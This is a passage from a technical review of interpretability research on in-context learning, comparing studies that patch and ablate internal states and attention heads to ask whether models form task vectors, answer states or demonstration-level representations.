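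Tao and colleagues raise a more serious alternative, that the vector might carry only a description of the source's query, which corresponds to the "French" outcome in the capitals example. The model could then solve that query during the target run and still produce "cat", because both prompts demonstrate the same task. From label remapping alone, they conclude only that the layers after the patch perform at least verbalization. Their case that inference has already happened before those layers depends on a second experiment, which changes the task and keeps the labels.

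### Cases with low accuracy and other limits

Tao and colleagues focus on settings where the model classifies at least 70% of queries correctly, and they adjusted the prompts to reach that level. They argue that failures below it don't count against their hypotheses, because a model that can't do the task may never form an answer to transfer. In the weaker settings they examined, with accuracy around 60% on two-label tasks and 40% on AGNews, flip rates usually followed the same pattern but less strongly. For instance, Gemma-7B was right 62% of the time on RTE with black/white labels, and the effect still appeared at layers 18 to 20. In rare cases, results were irregular even when accuracy was adequate, as with Mistral-7B on AGNews with animal names as labels.

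Selecting by accuracy is reasonable because it doesn't select for the result itself, but it limits the conclusion to tasks the model performs well on. If a model performs poorly with arbitrary labels, the experiment can't show whether inference failed, verbalization failed, or the two were never separate.

All five datasets are classification tasks, in which the answer is one of a few options and the label words are easy to swap. Tao and colleagues leave open whether the division extends to open-ended questions. It isn't obvious what verbalization would mean when the model maps France to Paris, since the answer is more or less the word itself. They use "inference" for whatever process yields the answer, including shortcuts such as checking for shared words, so they don't claim that the model truly reasons about implication. The layer ranges show where one can separate the two functions, not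 exactly where each starts and ends, and some layers on either side may do nothing relevant.

### Heads for the labels and heads for the mapping

Patching the whole residual stream does not identify which components produce the answer. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for those components among the attention heads. They use an existing division of in-context learning into task recognition (knowing which labels are possible) and task learning (knowing which inputs go with which labels). Task recognition in this sense is narrower than a task-level representation of the rule, because it concerns only the set of possible labels.

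A model scores each possible next word by comparing its final vector with a stored vector for that word, called the word's unembedding. Write $a$ for a head's output at the last token, $u_y$ for the unembedding of label $y$, $y^*$ for the correct label, and $P$ for the projection onto the space that the label unembeddings span. Each head gets two scores:

$$\mathrm{TR} = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{TL} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a^{\top}(u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

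The recognition score (TR) measures how much of the head's output lies in the directions of the label words. The learning score (TL) measures how strongly that part favours the correct label over the others. A head that raises "positive" and "negative" equally can have a high TR score but has a TL score of zero.

Yang and colleagues ranked the heads of six models on seven classification datasets, with eight demonstrations per prompt, and disabled the top 3% of each kind. In Llama 3 8B, disabling the recognition heads cut the share of outputs that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it. Disabling the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still tended to give a valid label, but often the wrong one.

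They then scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which leaves no mapping to learn. Disabling the learning heads now made little difference, but disabling the recognition heads still did great damage. When they instead replaced the labels with digits, disabling the recognition heads found with the original labels did little harm, while disabling the learning heads was about as harmful as before. This second result fits Tao and colleagues' account well. Learning heads chosen because they favour "positive" over "negative" still help when the labels are 1 and 0, so part of the process that selects the answer doesn't depend on the label words.

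The order of the heads also fits this view. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the top learning heads lie on average at layer 17 and the top recognition heads at layer 26. In all six models the recognition heads come later, by about 6 to 11 layers on average. The heads that favour the right answer therefore mostly come before those that promote the label words, although their names might suggest that the model recognises the task before it answers. Part of this gap could come from the method, because both scores compare a head's output with the vectors that the model uses at its final step. A middle-layer head would score low if it wrote the same information in another format that later layers then converted.

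Yang and colleagues also built task vectors from each kind of head. They summed the heads' average outputs, as in a function vector, and added the sum to zero-shot prompts at the middle layer. In Llama 3 8B, the vector from the recognition heads brought accuracy close to the few-shot level, and the vector from the learning heads helped less. In the two Qwen models, which were already better at zero-shot classification, the vector from the learning heads did as well as the one from the recognition heads. These results suggest that a vector can succeed on a classification task without conveying much of a rule. If the model already encodes whether a review is favourable, the vector may only need to make the permitted labels likely. Vectors from the learning heads did better in most of the models when the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment, which has no fixed labels.

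### Removing what the task does not need

In *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, argue that without demonstrations, the state at the query's last token holds information relevant to many possible tasks at once. For example, a model may complete "Donald Trump, label:" with "President" when the intended answer was "Male". They also argue that demonstrations help by removing the information the current task doesn't need.

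To test whether removal alone could be enough, they inserted a filter into zero-shot runs. It replaces the last token's state $h$, a vector of $d$ numbers, with

$$h\,W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad W_{\text{enc}} \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; W_{\text{dec}} \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d}$$

The first matrix compresses the state to $r$ numbers, and the second expands it again, so any information those $r$ numbers don't capture is lost. Cho and colleagues trained only the filter and stopped the last token from reading earlier positions after the filter. In Llama 3.2 1B, where $d$ is 2,048, filters with $r$ as low as 2 clearly improved accuracy on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment.

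In a variation close to label remapping, Cho and colleagues first trained the filter to produce "positive" and "negative", then retrained one of its halves to produce "A" and "B". Retraining only $W_{\text{dec}}$ gave 84% accuracy, compared with 88% when they trained both halves. The compressed state therefore contained the sentiment in a form that didn't depend on the original label words, which they note is consistent with Tao and colleagues' findings. Retraining only $W_{\text{enc}}$ gave 0%, but this is less informative. The frozen $W_{\text{dec}}$ confines the state to a few directions fitted to the old labels, so retraining $W_{\text{enc}}$ may have been unable to produce the new ones.

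A trained filter shows what the state contains but not what the model does with it, so Cho and colleagues measured the states in ordinary few-shot runs. As they added demonstrations, the variance of the last-token states in the middle and late layers became more concentrated along a single direction, which reached up to about 60% of the total. The share of variance in the part of the state that the filter keeps also rose, and it levelled off together with accuracy. Written instructions improved accuracy without a comparable change, so removal can't be the only way for a prompt to set a task.

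The causal evidence comes from disabling "denoising heads", the heads whose removal reduces that share. Disabling them reduced accuracy by the largest proportion when no demonstration had the query's correct label, so the models couldn't copy the answer from the prompt. The table gives accuracy in this condition, averaged over six classification datasets.

| Model | Eight demonstrations | Denoising heads disabled | Same number of random heads disabled |
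|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.5% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.7% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 23.5% | 11.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 48.7% | 37.5% | 46.3% |

Accuracy almost disappears only in the smallest model. In the larger models, Cho and colleagues searched only some layers for denoising heads, so the remaining accuracy may come from heads they didn't find or from another mechanism. With ordinary demonstrations, the smallest model's accuracy fell less, from 71% to 55%.

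One closely examined denoising head attends almost entirely to the query's own tokens, even though the demonstrations determine what it should keep. If the other denoising heads behave similarly, they use the task already identified at the last token to select information from the query. On a two-way classification task, the result would be close to Tao and colleagues' answer state. If the model keeps only whether a review is favourable, it has the answer but has not yet converted it into a label word.

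### A conflict or a later stage

A task vector and an answer state could belong to one computation. The model could first compress the demonstrations into $\mathcal{A}(S)$, then apply the result to the query, then word the answer:

$$T([S,x]) = V(f(x;\mathcal{A}(S));S)$$

This view takes Hendel and colleagues' formula as an account of inference and adds a verbalization step, in which the model has to go back to the demonstrations for the label words. Their experiments could hardly have revealed this step, since the answers were mostly ordinary words such as "Yellow" that need no special labels.

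The staged account predicts that, within one model, an early patch transfers the rule and a later patch transfers the answer. Variengien and Winsor found this order for questions about short stories. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports the same order in a Llama model that adds a number of days to a weekday. The number to be added reaches the last token at layer 15. In 81% of cases, patching the whole state there changed this number but kept the target's own starting day, a result that corresponds to "Tokyo". The starting day seems to arrive at layer 18, and the answer appears at about the same layer, so the state holds the operation about three layers before it holds the result. Neither study taught its tasks through demonstrations, so they show that this order is possible but don't establish that in-context learning follows it.

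Comparing depths across studies gives only rough support. Todd and colleagues added function vectors about a third of the way through the layers, and the vectors lost most of their effect in late layers. In Tao and colleagues' models, the answer effect begins between 43% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 64% (Gemma-7B) of the way through. The task effect comes first, as expected if there are two stages, but the margin is small in Llama, and Yang and colleagues could still steer models with vectors added at the midpoint. Hendel and colleagues' best layers were also intermediate, and they tested none of Tao and colleagues' models. The depths are compatible with two stages but can't establish that one state turns into the other.

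*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) proposes that the model first collects the valid answer options and then chooses between them, an order that seems to contradict Tao and colleagues. Its test patches the state from a sentiment prompt into a multiple-choice prompt. After patches in early layers, the model still produced one of the multiple-choice options, which the paper interprets as a sign that it was still collecting them. The same result would follow if the early state contained nothing decisive, as in layers 1 to 17 of Gemma-7B. The two proposals may also be compatible. A model could make "true" and "false" more likely early and still replace them later, since the answer taken from a true/false prompt at layer 18 came out as "cat".

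Differences between tasks may explain more of the disagreement than differences in depth. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, a small filter improved the model's performance at matching people to their professions, but no filter of any size helped it match countries to their capitals. Their explanation is that many people share a profession, so the model can discard most of its information about a person, whereas each capital belongs to one country, so the answer still identifies the input. The best evidence for task vectors comes from tasks that are close to one-to-one, such as capitals, antonyms and verb forms, while all of Tao and colleagues' tasks sort many inputs into two or four classes. A compact answer that is independent of its wording may exist mainly in the second kind of task.

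## The case that information stays with the demonstrations

On the demonstration-level view, no single state represents the task. In the capitals prompt, the model would have to use the separate states at "Madrid" and "Cairo" to compute the answer for France at the last token.

Some tasks seem to need information to stay with the demonstrations. One pair is often enough to suggest "give the capital", because the model already knows the capitals. But if an arbitrary sorting rule gives "cat" the label 0 and "monkeys" the label 1, the rule could depend on length, grammatical number or the first letter, and only further demonstrations narrow it down. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context Learning*, compared both kinds of task in LLaMA 7B. A single demonstration raised accuracy on capitals from zero to 70%. When the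 rule was to label strings 0 if they had fewer than six characters and 1 otherwise, the model needed more than seven demonstrations to pass 80%.

### Patching the answer positions

The same team published a revised version in 2026 as *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, with more models and tasks. A typical prompt is "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is". Following Hendel and colleagues, the team saved the state at the final "is", which they call a global task vector, and patched it into a prompt that contained only a query.

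To test the rival hypothesis, they saved the states at the answer words of the demonstrations, here the tokens 0 and 1. They call each of these states a local task vector. They then used the saved states to replace those at the answer positions of a dummy prompt, which had the same number of demonstrations but different inputs and random labels, so that it contained no rule of its own. The prompts had eight demonstrations for most sorting tasks and four for knowledge tasks such as capitals.

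The table gives results for LLaMA 7B at the best layer for each patch. Simple strings contain only the letters a and b, while complex strings mix letters and cases. The digit rule separates digits below 5 from the rest, and the number-pair rule depends on whether the second number is at least as large as the first.

| Task | Real demonstrations | Single vector, one prompt | Single vector, averaged over prompts | Answer-position states |
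|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple strings | 79% | 49% | 63% | 66% |
| Complex strings | 80% | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Digits | 69% | 63% | 57% | 65% |
| Number pairs, 16 demonstrations | 67% | 53% | 49% | 55% |
| Country to capital | 86% | 83% | 92% | 80% |
| Antonyms | 86% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| Person to religion | 87% | 49% | 71% | 80% |

Guessing between 0 and 1 would be right half the time, so the single vector conveys almost nothing on complex strings. The answer-position states raise accuracy to 65%, about halfway between guessing and the normal 80%. For capitals, the single vector is enough, and its averaged form outperforms the demonstrations. This contrast is the main evidence for the demonstration-level view, but it is weaker on the other sorting tasks. The answer-position states beat the averaged vector by only three points on simple strings, and the one-prompt vector by two on digits.

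The pattern also has exceptions in other models. In Vicuna 7B, a chat model, the averaged single vector scored 80% on number pairs, while the answer-position states and eight real demonstrations each scored 57%. In Pythia 12B, the averaged vector scored 72% on simple strings, compared with 59% for the answer-position states. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of patch works for every task and model, and they don't know why. The results for strings in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B fit their account better, since the answer-position states scored seven to nine points higher than the averaged vector.

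The comparison is also uneven because the two patches go into different prompts. The dummy prompt has random labels, which still show that the answer should be 0 or 1, but the single vector goes into a prompt with only a query. Zheng and colleagues report that after a failed single-vector patch, the model often produced a word that was neither label, which they counted as an error. Part of the single vector's deficit could therefore come from missing information about the labels rather than the rule. Patching the single vector into the random-label prompt would remove this difference.

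### What the answer positions contain

Zheng and colleagues also set the states at the answer words to zero. Accuracy on capitals held up until they had erased all of these states, whereas accuracy on string length fell gradually with each additional erasure. The capitals demonstrations thus seem to duplicate one another, while each string-length demonstration seems to contribute something the others don't.

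For capitals, patching the answer positions worked best at layers 6 to 10, while patching the single vector worked best at layers 12 to 15. Zheng and colleagues infer that the local states converge into a global one. They found no such later stage for string length, and they suggest that its local states remain different and complementary, so that merging them would lose information.

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether an answer position simply stores its own demonstration. In the string task, such a record would include the length of the string. They found the directions in which the states vary with length and removed ten of them at one layer. This lowered accuracy in early layers but made little difference from about layer 13. They conclude that the later states hold an abstraction from the question and answer that no longer depends on the exact length.

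Timing could also explain the result. If most of the information needed for the prediction has already reached the last token by layer 13, removing information from the answer positions after that layer would do little harm, whatever those positions contain. Patching worked best at layers before 13.

### A task vector as one blended demonstration

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, by Dong, Jiang and colleagues, also supports this view. It accepts that patching a task vector works on many tasks, but proposes that the vector acts as a single demonstration blended from the original ones. If so, a vector can convey only as much as one example could, and a model that does better with its full prompt must be using more than that vector. The 2025 preprint describes the blend as a weighted sum, while the ICLR 2026 version describes it more loosely as a representative demonstration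 distilled from the originals.

The argument starts from a simplified transformer that has to learn a linear rule. Each input $x_i$ and output $y_i$ is a vector, and an unknown matrix $W$ links them by $y_i = Wx_i$. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the best single layer of attention in this setting estimates the matrix from the demonstrations and applies it to the query $x$:

$$\hat{W} \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat{y} = \hat{W}x$$

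Each demonstration adds one term to the sum. Now replace all the demonstrations with one blend, using weights $\beta_i$:

$$\tilde{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \quad \tilde{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i, \qquad \hat{W} \propto \tilde{y}\tilde{x}^{\top}, \quad \hat{y} \propto (\tilde{x}^{\top}x)\,\tilde{y}$$

The estimate now has a single term, so its output is always a multiple of $\tilde{y}$, and the query affects only the size and sign. This makes the estimate a rank-one matrix, where rank is the number of independent directions that a matrix's outputs can take. One blended demonstration therefore can't convey a high-rank mapping, which needs more directions.

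Switching the case of a letter is a small example. Let "a" be the vector $(1,0)$ and "A" be $(0,1)$. The demonstrations "a → A" and "A → a" each contribute one term, and the sum is the matrix that swaps the two letters:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

An equal blend of the two demonstrations has $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ as both its input and its output. The estimated matrix is then

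$$\tilde{y}\tilde{x}^{\top} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This sends both "a" and "A" to $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, halfway between the two, so the output preserves the letter but not its case. Changing the weights doesn't help. If a rank-one matrix sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, both must lie along its only output direction, so $x = cy$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix to both sides gives $y = cx$, so $c^2 = 1$ and $x = \pm y$. The only two-way mappings a rank-one matrix allows are therefore copying and reversing the sign.

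### Tasks that run in both directions

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on what they call bijection tasks, which combine a mapping with its inverse, as in the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The table shows LLaMA 7B's accuracy, first with ten demonstrations and then with a task vector patched into a prompt with no demonstrations.

| Pair | One direction | Reverse direction | Both directions mixed |
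|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| Present and gerund | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| Singular and plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |
| English and French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |
| Present and past | 98% / 91% | 99% / 96% | 52% / 33% |

The difference is clearest for letter case. With demonstrations the model never made a mistake, but with the vector it usually produced the right letter and often in the wrong case, as in the small example. Across all eight pairs tested, accuracy was lower with the vector than with demonstrations, by an average of 5 to 9 points on one-way tasks and 27 points on two-way tasks. Copying and antonyms, which correspond to $x = y$ and $x = -y$, were exceptions, with accuracies of 98% and 73% with the vector.

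Some of the two-way tasks were hard even with demonstrations, so a low score for the vector doesn't always mean the limit is specific to vectors. This matters when comparing families of tasks. The next table gives average accuracy in Llama 13B and Pythia 12B.

| Task family | Llama, vector only | Llama, one demonstration | Llama, four demonstrations | Pythia, vector only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and lists | 86.2% | 73.7% | 88.1% | 84.7% |
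| Word forms and antonyms | 85.2% | 56.2% | 88.9% | 82.6% |
| Translation | 73.5% | 57.8% | 83.3% | 62.1% |
| Factual knowledge | 68.8% | 69.5% | 84.8% | 63.3% |
| Two-way tasks | 50.7% | 44.8% | 67.2% | 42.3% |

With the vector, Pythia reaches 42% on the two-way tasks, compared with 62% to 85% on the other families. But even with four demonstrations, it reaches only 58% on the two-way tasks, a gap of about 16 points. The gap is similar for factual knowledge, where Pythia scores 63% with the vector and 78% with four demonstrations. The two gaps are also similar in Llama. The matched pairs in the previous table are therefore better evidence for the rank limit than these family averages.

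The second table also lets us check directly whether a vector acts as one demonstration. The vector and one real demonstration perform almost equally on factual knowledge, but the vector is 29 points better on word forms. This gap doesn't refute the idea, since a blend of ten examples may be clearer than any one of them, but it does mean the vector is very different from an ordinary example.

Taken literally, the rank limit also rules out mappings that task vectors handle well. A rank-one matrix sends every query to a multiple of the same vector, so it couldn't map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo either. In the real model, later layers must supply the individual capitals from what they learned in training, and the linear theory has no equivalent step. It is unclear why those layers couldn't also supply the direction of a two-way mapping.

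Another possible explanation for the failure, which involves no limit on rank, is that the last token holds a rule the model has already narrowed to the source prompt's own query. If that query is "D", the state at the last arrow might specify only "to lower case", the half of the rule that "D" needs. Patching this state into a prompt ending in "c" would then give the right letter in the wrong case. If the source queries included both upper-case and lower-case letters, accuracy would again be near 50%. Sorting the errors by the case of the source query would show whether this explanation is correct.

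Dong and colleagues also found that patching earlier arrows can help. When they patched task vectors into every arrow of a four-demonstration prompt instead of only the last, Llama 13B's accuracy on two-way tasks rose from 70.4% to 72.5%. Their theory treats all the arrows equally, but it assumes that attention runs both forwards and backwards. They concede that the last arrow dominates in real language models, because only it can attend to the whole prompt.

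### Replacing all the demonstrations at once

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026), a paper in the ICLR 2026 listings, makes the strongest claim against a single task state. Its main experiments use the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B and eight tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, repeating it, counting its letters and giving its antonym, with five demonstrations in each prompt. For each position they studied, Cheng and Zhang averaged the states from ten source prompts and wrote the average into prompts for another task.

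Cheng and Zhang first tested three positions individually: the last token of the demonstrations, a separator and the first token of the query. From layer 4 onwards, probes identified the task perfectly at the demonstration token and the separator. Yet replacing the state at any one of the three positions never made the model switch tasks, at any layer. They then replaced the states at all the demonstration tokens together. At layer 8, patching states from capitalisation prompts into word repetition prompts made the model switch tasks in 96% of 50 trials. The effect was limited to a narrow range of layers, with switch rates of 15% at layer 4 and 30% at layer 12.

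Hendel and colleagues found their task vector at the last token before the answer, which is not one of the three positions, so the zero result doesn't refute them. The paper's own results are compatible with such a vector, because adding noise at the query position disrupted the task by 53% to 100%, while adding it at any single demonstration position didn't disrupt it at all.

The 96% also comes from one favourable pair. In the full table of 56 ordered pairs, 43 show no transfer, and the average is about 12%. Most of these figures are based on ten trials, and zero successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%. The estimate for the best pair is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Smaller replications in three other models, again with capitalisation and repetition, gave transfer rates of 40% to 90% at a similar relative depth.

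Many of the 56 pairs are poor tests because the tasks take different inputs. For example, patching the number-doubling task into a prompt about words can't produce a correct answer, since there is no number to double, and in the full table this task never transfers to any other. Among only the four tasks that take ordinary words, the average rises to 35%, but the results are still uneven. Letter counting transferred to capitalisation in every trial, while word repetition never did.

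### The output-template explanation

Cheng and Zhang propose that the demonstrations mainly hold a template for the output, such as "one word in capitals" or "the same word twice", rather than an abstract rule. Their evidence is less clear than the proposal, but if they are right, patching in the states of a whole set of demonstrations would transfer the form of the answer.

One test patches from "repeat the word" into a task where the input includes the number of repetitions, such as "cat 3". Transfer was 100% when the number was two and 0% when it was three or four. Cheng and Zhang take this as strong evidence that the template specifies the exact number of output tokens. But a patch with no effect would produce the same scores. For "cat 2", the correct answer to both tasks is "cat cat", so an ineffective patch would score 100%. For "cat 3", it would leave the output as "cat cat cat" and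 score 0%.

Cheng and Zhang also report 0% transfer between tasks with the same meaning but different output formats, and count this as evidence for templates. It seems at least as reasonable to infer the opposite, because the prompts differed only in format, and a template in the patched states should have imposed the source's format on the target. Cheng and Zhang can answer that templates transfer only where they are compatible, but they have no independent measure of compatibility. The similarity of the internal states correlates with transfer at only 0.31, which would account for about a tenth of the variation. Matching output token counts don't predict transfer either. Pairs with matching counts transferred in 0% or 10% of trials, while the most successful pair had different counts.

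Cheng and Zhang also tested transfer between prompts with different sentiment labels. Transfer was 95% to 100% between positive/negative and good/bad, and 25% to 55% between words and the symbols + and −. They interpret the high figures as a sign of an abstract sentiment template separate from the label words. Such a template, which specifies the classification but leaves the label words open, is close to what others would call a rule. Changing the labels also changes the output format, so these results fit poorly with the claim that a change of format prevents transfer.

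### Several copies of one rule

A defender of the task-level view can accept that the information is spread over the demonstrations and still deny that it is instance-level. Each demonstration position might hold the whole rule, in which case the model would have several task-level states instead of one, and the last token could read the rule from any of them. Zheng and colleagues come close to this position when they call the states at the answer words "rule vectors" in the title of their 2024 paper. The architecture allows it, because the answer word in the fifth demonstration, for example, can attend to the four demonstrations before it.

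One of Cheng and Zhang's results fits this reply better than their own account. They replaced random subsets of the roughly 19 output tokens in the demonstrations. Replacing up to seven gave at most 1% transfer, replacing ten gave 10%, and replacing all of them gave 90%. They conclude that every position contributes necessary information, but the positions they left alone still held the target's task. If each position has a copy of the rule, a few intact copies may be enough to keep the model on its original task, and only a complete replacement will remove them all. This would also explain why noise at a single demonstration position was harmless, since it should have done harm if the positions held different, indispensable parts.

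*One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) concludes from a large set of tasks that complex ones depend on several vectors for separate subtasks. This is evidence against a single task vector, but a vector that specifies a subtask for any input is still a task-level representation, only of a smaller task.

Even when one extracted vector fails, another single vector might work. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2026) reports that directly trained vectors are more accurate than vectors extracted from a model's states, and that they work at arbitrary layers and positions. Some failures may therefore come from the extraction method. However, a trained vector shows only what the model can respond to, and the model may never form such a vector when it reads demonstrations.

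The results of Zheng and colleagues test the reply more directly. Besides patching the answer-position states of one prompt, they averaged the states at each position over many prompts and patched in the averages. Because the demonstrations differ between prompts, averaging removes most of what is specific to any one demonstration and keeps what they share. If the states hold copies of the rule, the averages should work nearly as well as the states from a single prompt.

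Averaging the local states across prompts barely affected accuracy on knowledge tasks. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy changed by at most three points on any of the five tasks, and rose more often than it fell. Even if these states are located at the demonstrations, their usefulness doesn't depend on which demonstrations the prompt contained. Zheng and colleagues emphasize a different test, in which averaging across the positions of a single prompt brought accuracy on knowledge tasks to nearly zero. They read this as evidence that the local states hold different information. Since averaging across prompts did little harm, the damage may come from mixing positions rather than demonstrations.

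On the sorting tasks, averaging the answer-position states over prompts lowered accuracy by five to seven points in both models. With strings, these states led the averaged single vector by seven to nine points when they came from a single prompt, but by only one to three after averaging. Most of their advantage on these tasks therefore came from the particular strings and labels in the prompt, as the demonstration-level view predicts.

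## Alternative tasks: changing the rule and keeping the inputs

A capitals prompt and a languages prompt differ in more than their rules, so an output of "Tokyo" could come from a patch that only made city names more likely, as in the sceptical reading of function vectors. Prompts that differ in topic or label words raise the same doubt. An alternative task can remove it by keeping the same inputs and, where possible, the same output labels, and changing only the rule that links them. Hendel and colleagues' conflict experiment did this only partly, because its paired tasks shared inputs but could produce different kinds of output.

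When both tasks use the same labels, a patch that transfers only vocabulary, topic or label words changes nothing. But sharing labels also leaves few possible answers, so the remaining hypotheses often predict the same one.

### Two tasks with two labels

Another constructed example uses two tasks that sort words into true and false. A word is true in the source task, A, if it names an animal, and true in the target task, B, if it has more than five letters.

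> Source: lion → true, window → false, monkey → true, cup → false, horse →
>
> Target: lion → false, window → true, monkey → true, cup → false, kettle →

Here $s$ is the source query (horse) and $t$ is the target query (kettle). If the patch has no effect, the model gives its ordinary answer to the target, $B(t)$, which is true because "kettle" is a long word. If the patch moves the task, the model applies A to the target query and gives $A(t)$, which is false because a kettle is not an animal. If the patch moves the source's answer, the model gives $A(s)$, which is true because a horse is an animal. An output of "false" would therefore show that the task moved, while "true" could mean either that the answer moved or that the patch had no effect.

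Using a different query only changes which hypotheses make the same prediction. With three hypotheses and two labels, at least two hypotheses must predict the same label in every trial, so no single trial can separate all three.

A set of trials can do this. Suppose an experimenter runs 400 trials in which $A(s)$, $A(t)$ and $B(t)$ are independent and each is true half the time. The eight combinations of true and false then occur about 50 times each. Swapping true and false throughout doesn't change what a trial can show, so the eight combinations form four groups of about 100 trials each.

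| Target query | Source query | No effect, $B(t)$ | Task moved, $A(t)$ | Answer moved, $A(s)$ | A changed output means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | horse | true | false | true | task transfer |
| spider | spoon | true | true | false | answer transfer |
| kettle | spoon | true | false | false | either |
| spider | horse | true | true | true | neither |

The next table shows how many outputs per hundred trials should change under each hypothesis. It includes a patch that only disrupts the model, making it pick a label at random.

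| Hypothesis | Task only | Answer only | Either | Neither | All 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task transfer | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Answer transfer | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Random label | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |

Perfect task transfer, perfect answer transfer and plain disruption all change half of the outputs, so a pooled count cannot distinguish them. Counting changes separately in each group can, even if the patch has different effects in different trials. For example, if each group has 100 trials, the four groups might show 60, 30, 80 and 10 changes. The 10 changes in the last group suggest that the model chose at random in about 20% of trials, because a random label differs from the original half the time. Subtracting these 10 random changes from each of the first two groups leaves 50% for task transfer and 20% for answer transfer.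 The third group should then show 50 + 20 + 10 = 80 changes, which matches its count.

A fourth hypothesis is that the patch carries only a description of the source's query, in which case the target run applies its own rule to that query and gives $B(s)$. "Horse" has five letters, so this hypothesis also predicts "false" in the first row. Including it splits each group in two, which leaves eight groups of about 50 trials.

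### The alternative tasks on MultiNLI

Label remapping left this fourth hypothesis open because both prompts taught the same rule. Tao and colleagues addressed it in a second experiment with an alternative task, which changed the rule in the source prompt. The target prompt still asked whether one sentence implied the other, and both prompts used "true" and "false".

The four alternative tasks use simple rules meant to keep the inputs unchanged, balance the labels and allow reasonable accuracy. Two of them classify pairs of MultiNLI sentences by source, one separating government files from fiction and the other separating government files from telephone recordings. In both, "true" means government. In the word-overlap task, the label is "true" if every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. In the negation task, the label is "true" if the second sentence contains no "not",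 "no" or "n't".

Every sentence pair has one label for entailment and another for the alternative task, so the two prompts can contain the same demonstrations with different labels. Prompts contained 32 demonstrations for the two 7B models and 16 for the two larger models, and testing used 300 examples. Tao and colleagues also placed an instruction before each example, such as "Determine whether they come from government files or fiction", so the models received the rule in words as well as through demonstrations. They added the instructions because none of the wordings they tried without them gave adequate accuracy.

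The table gives the accuracy on each source task and the layers of the first plateau in its flip-rate curve. Tao and colleagues match this plateau to the middle stage of the remapping experiment. In the baseline, the question in both prompts is about entailment.

| Source task | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (baseline) | 80%, 18–27 | 79%, 17–31 | 88%, 24–45 | 86%, 34–79 |
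| Government or fiction | 61%, 18–20 | 86%, 16–18 | 74%, 24–28 | 84%, 40–52 |
| Government or telephone | 71%, 18–20 | 95%, 16–18 | 94%, 24–28 | 99%, 41–52 |
| Negation | 59%, 18–20 | 59%, 16–18 | 75%, 24–26 | 78%, 34–52 |
| Word overlap | 58%, 18–20 | 78%, 16–18 | 69%, 24–28 | 81%, 34–52 |

Tao and colleagues report that flip rates rise sharply at the same layer as in the remapping experiment. The layers match closely in the two Gemma models, but in Llama the flip rates for the two source-of-text tasks start rising six or seven layers later than for the others. Because the height and position of the peaks also varied between tasks, Tao and colleagues don't apply their usual 70% threshold here. They require only that the flip rate rise well above 50%, the rate for random guessing, before the layers at which label remapping stops working. Every setting met this standard except one in Mistral-7B.

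### What the filter leaves

The interpretation of this result depends on which trials it counts. As in the remapping experiment, Tao and colleagues kept a trial only if the source's answer differed from the target's unpatched output ($A(s) \neq B(t)$). This keeps the "answer only" and "either" groups and discards the other two, including every trial in which only task transfer predicts a change.

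If the labels are independent and balanced, 200 of the 400 trials remain. Answer transfer predicts a flip in all of them. Task transfer predicts a flip only in the "either" group, which is a rate of 50%. A copied query also gives 50%, since $B(s)$ matches $A(s)$ half the time. A patch that moves the rule perfectly therefore has the same flip rate as random guessing.

A rate above 50% is informative for the same reason. Let $r$ be the flip rate and $q$ the share of kept trials in which the model outputs $A(s)$ because the patch carried what determines that answer. In the remaining trials, the other mechanisms give the predicted label at most half the time, so

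$$r \le q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad q \ge 2r - 1$$

A flip rate of 70% would require transfer of the source's answer in at least 40% of the kept trials, and a rate of 90% in at least 80%. The experiment thus provides evidence against a state that holds only the rule, though Tao and colleagues don't present it that way. They don't consider the outcome $A(t)$. They set out to reject a different alternative, a "task-agnostic" copy of the query, and conclude that the earlier layers have already carried out inference.

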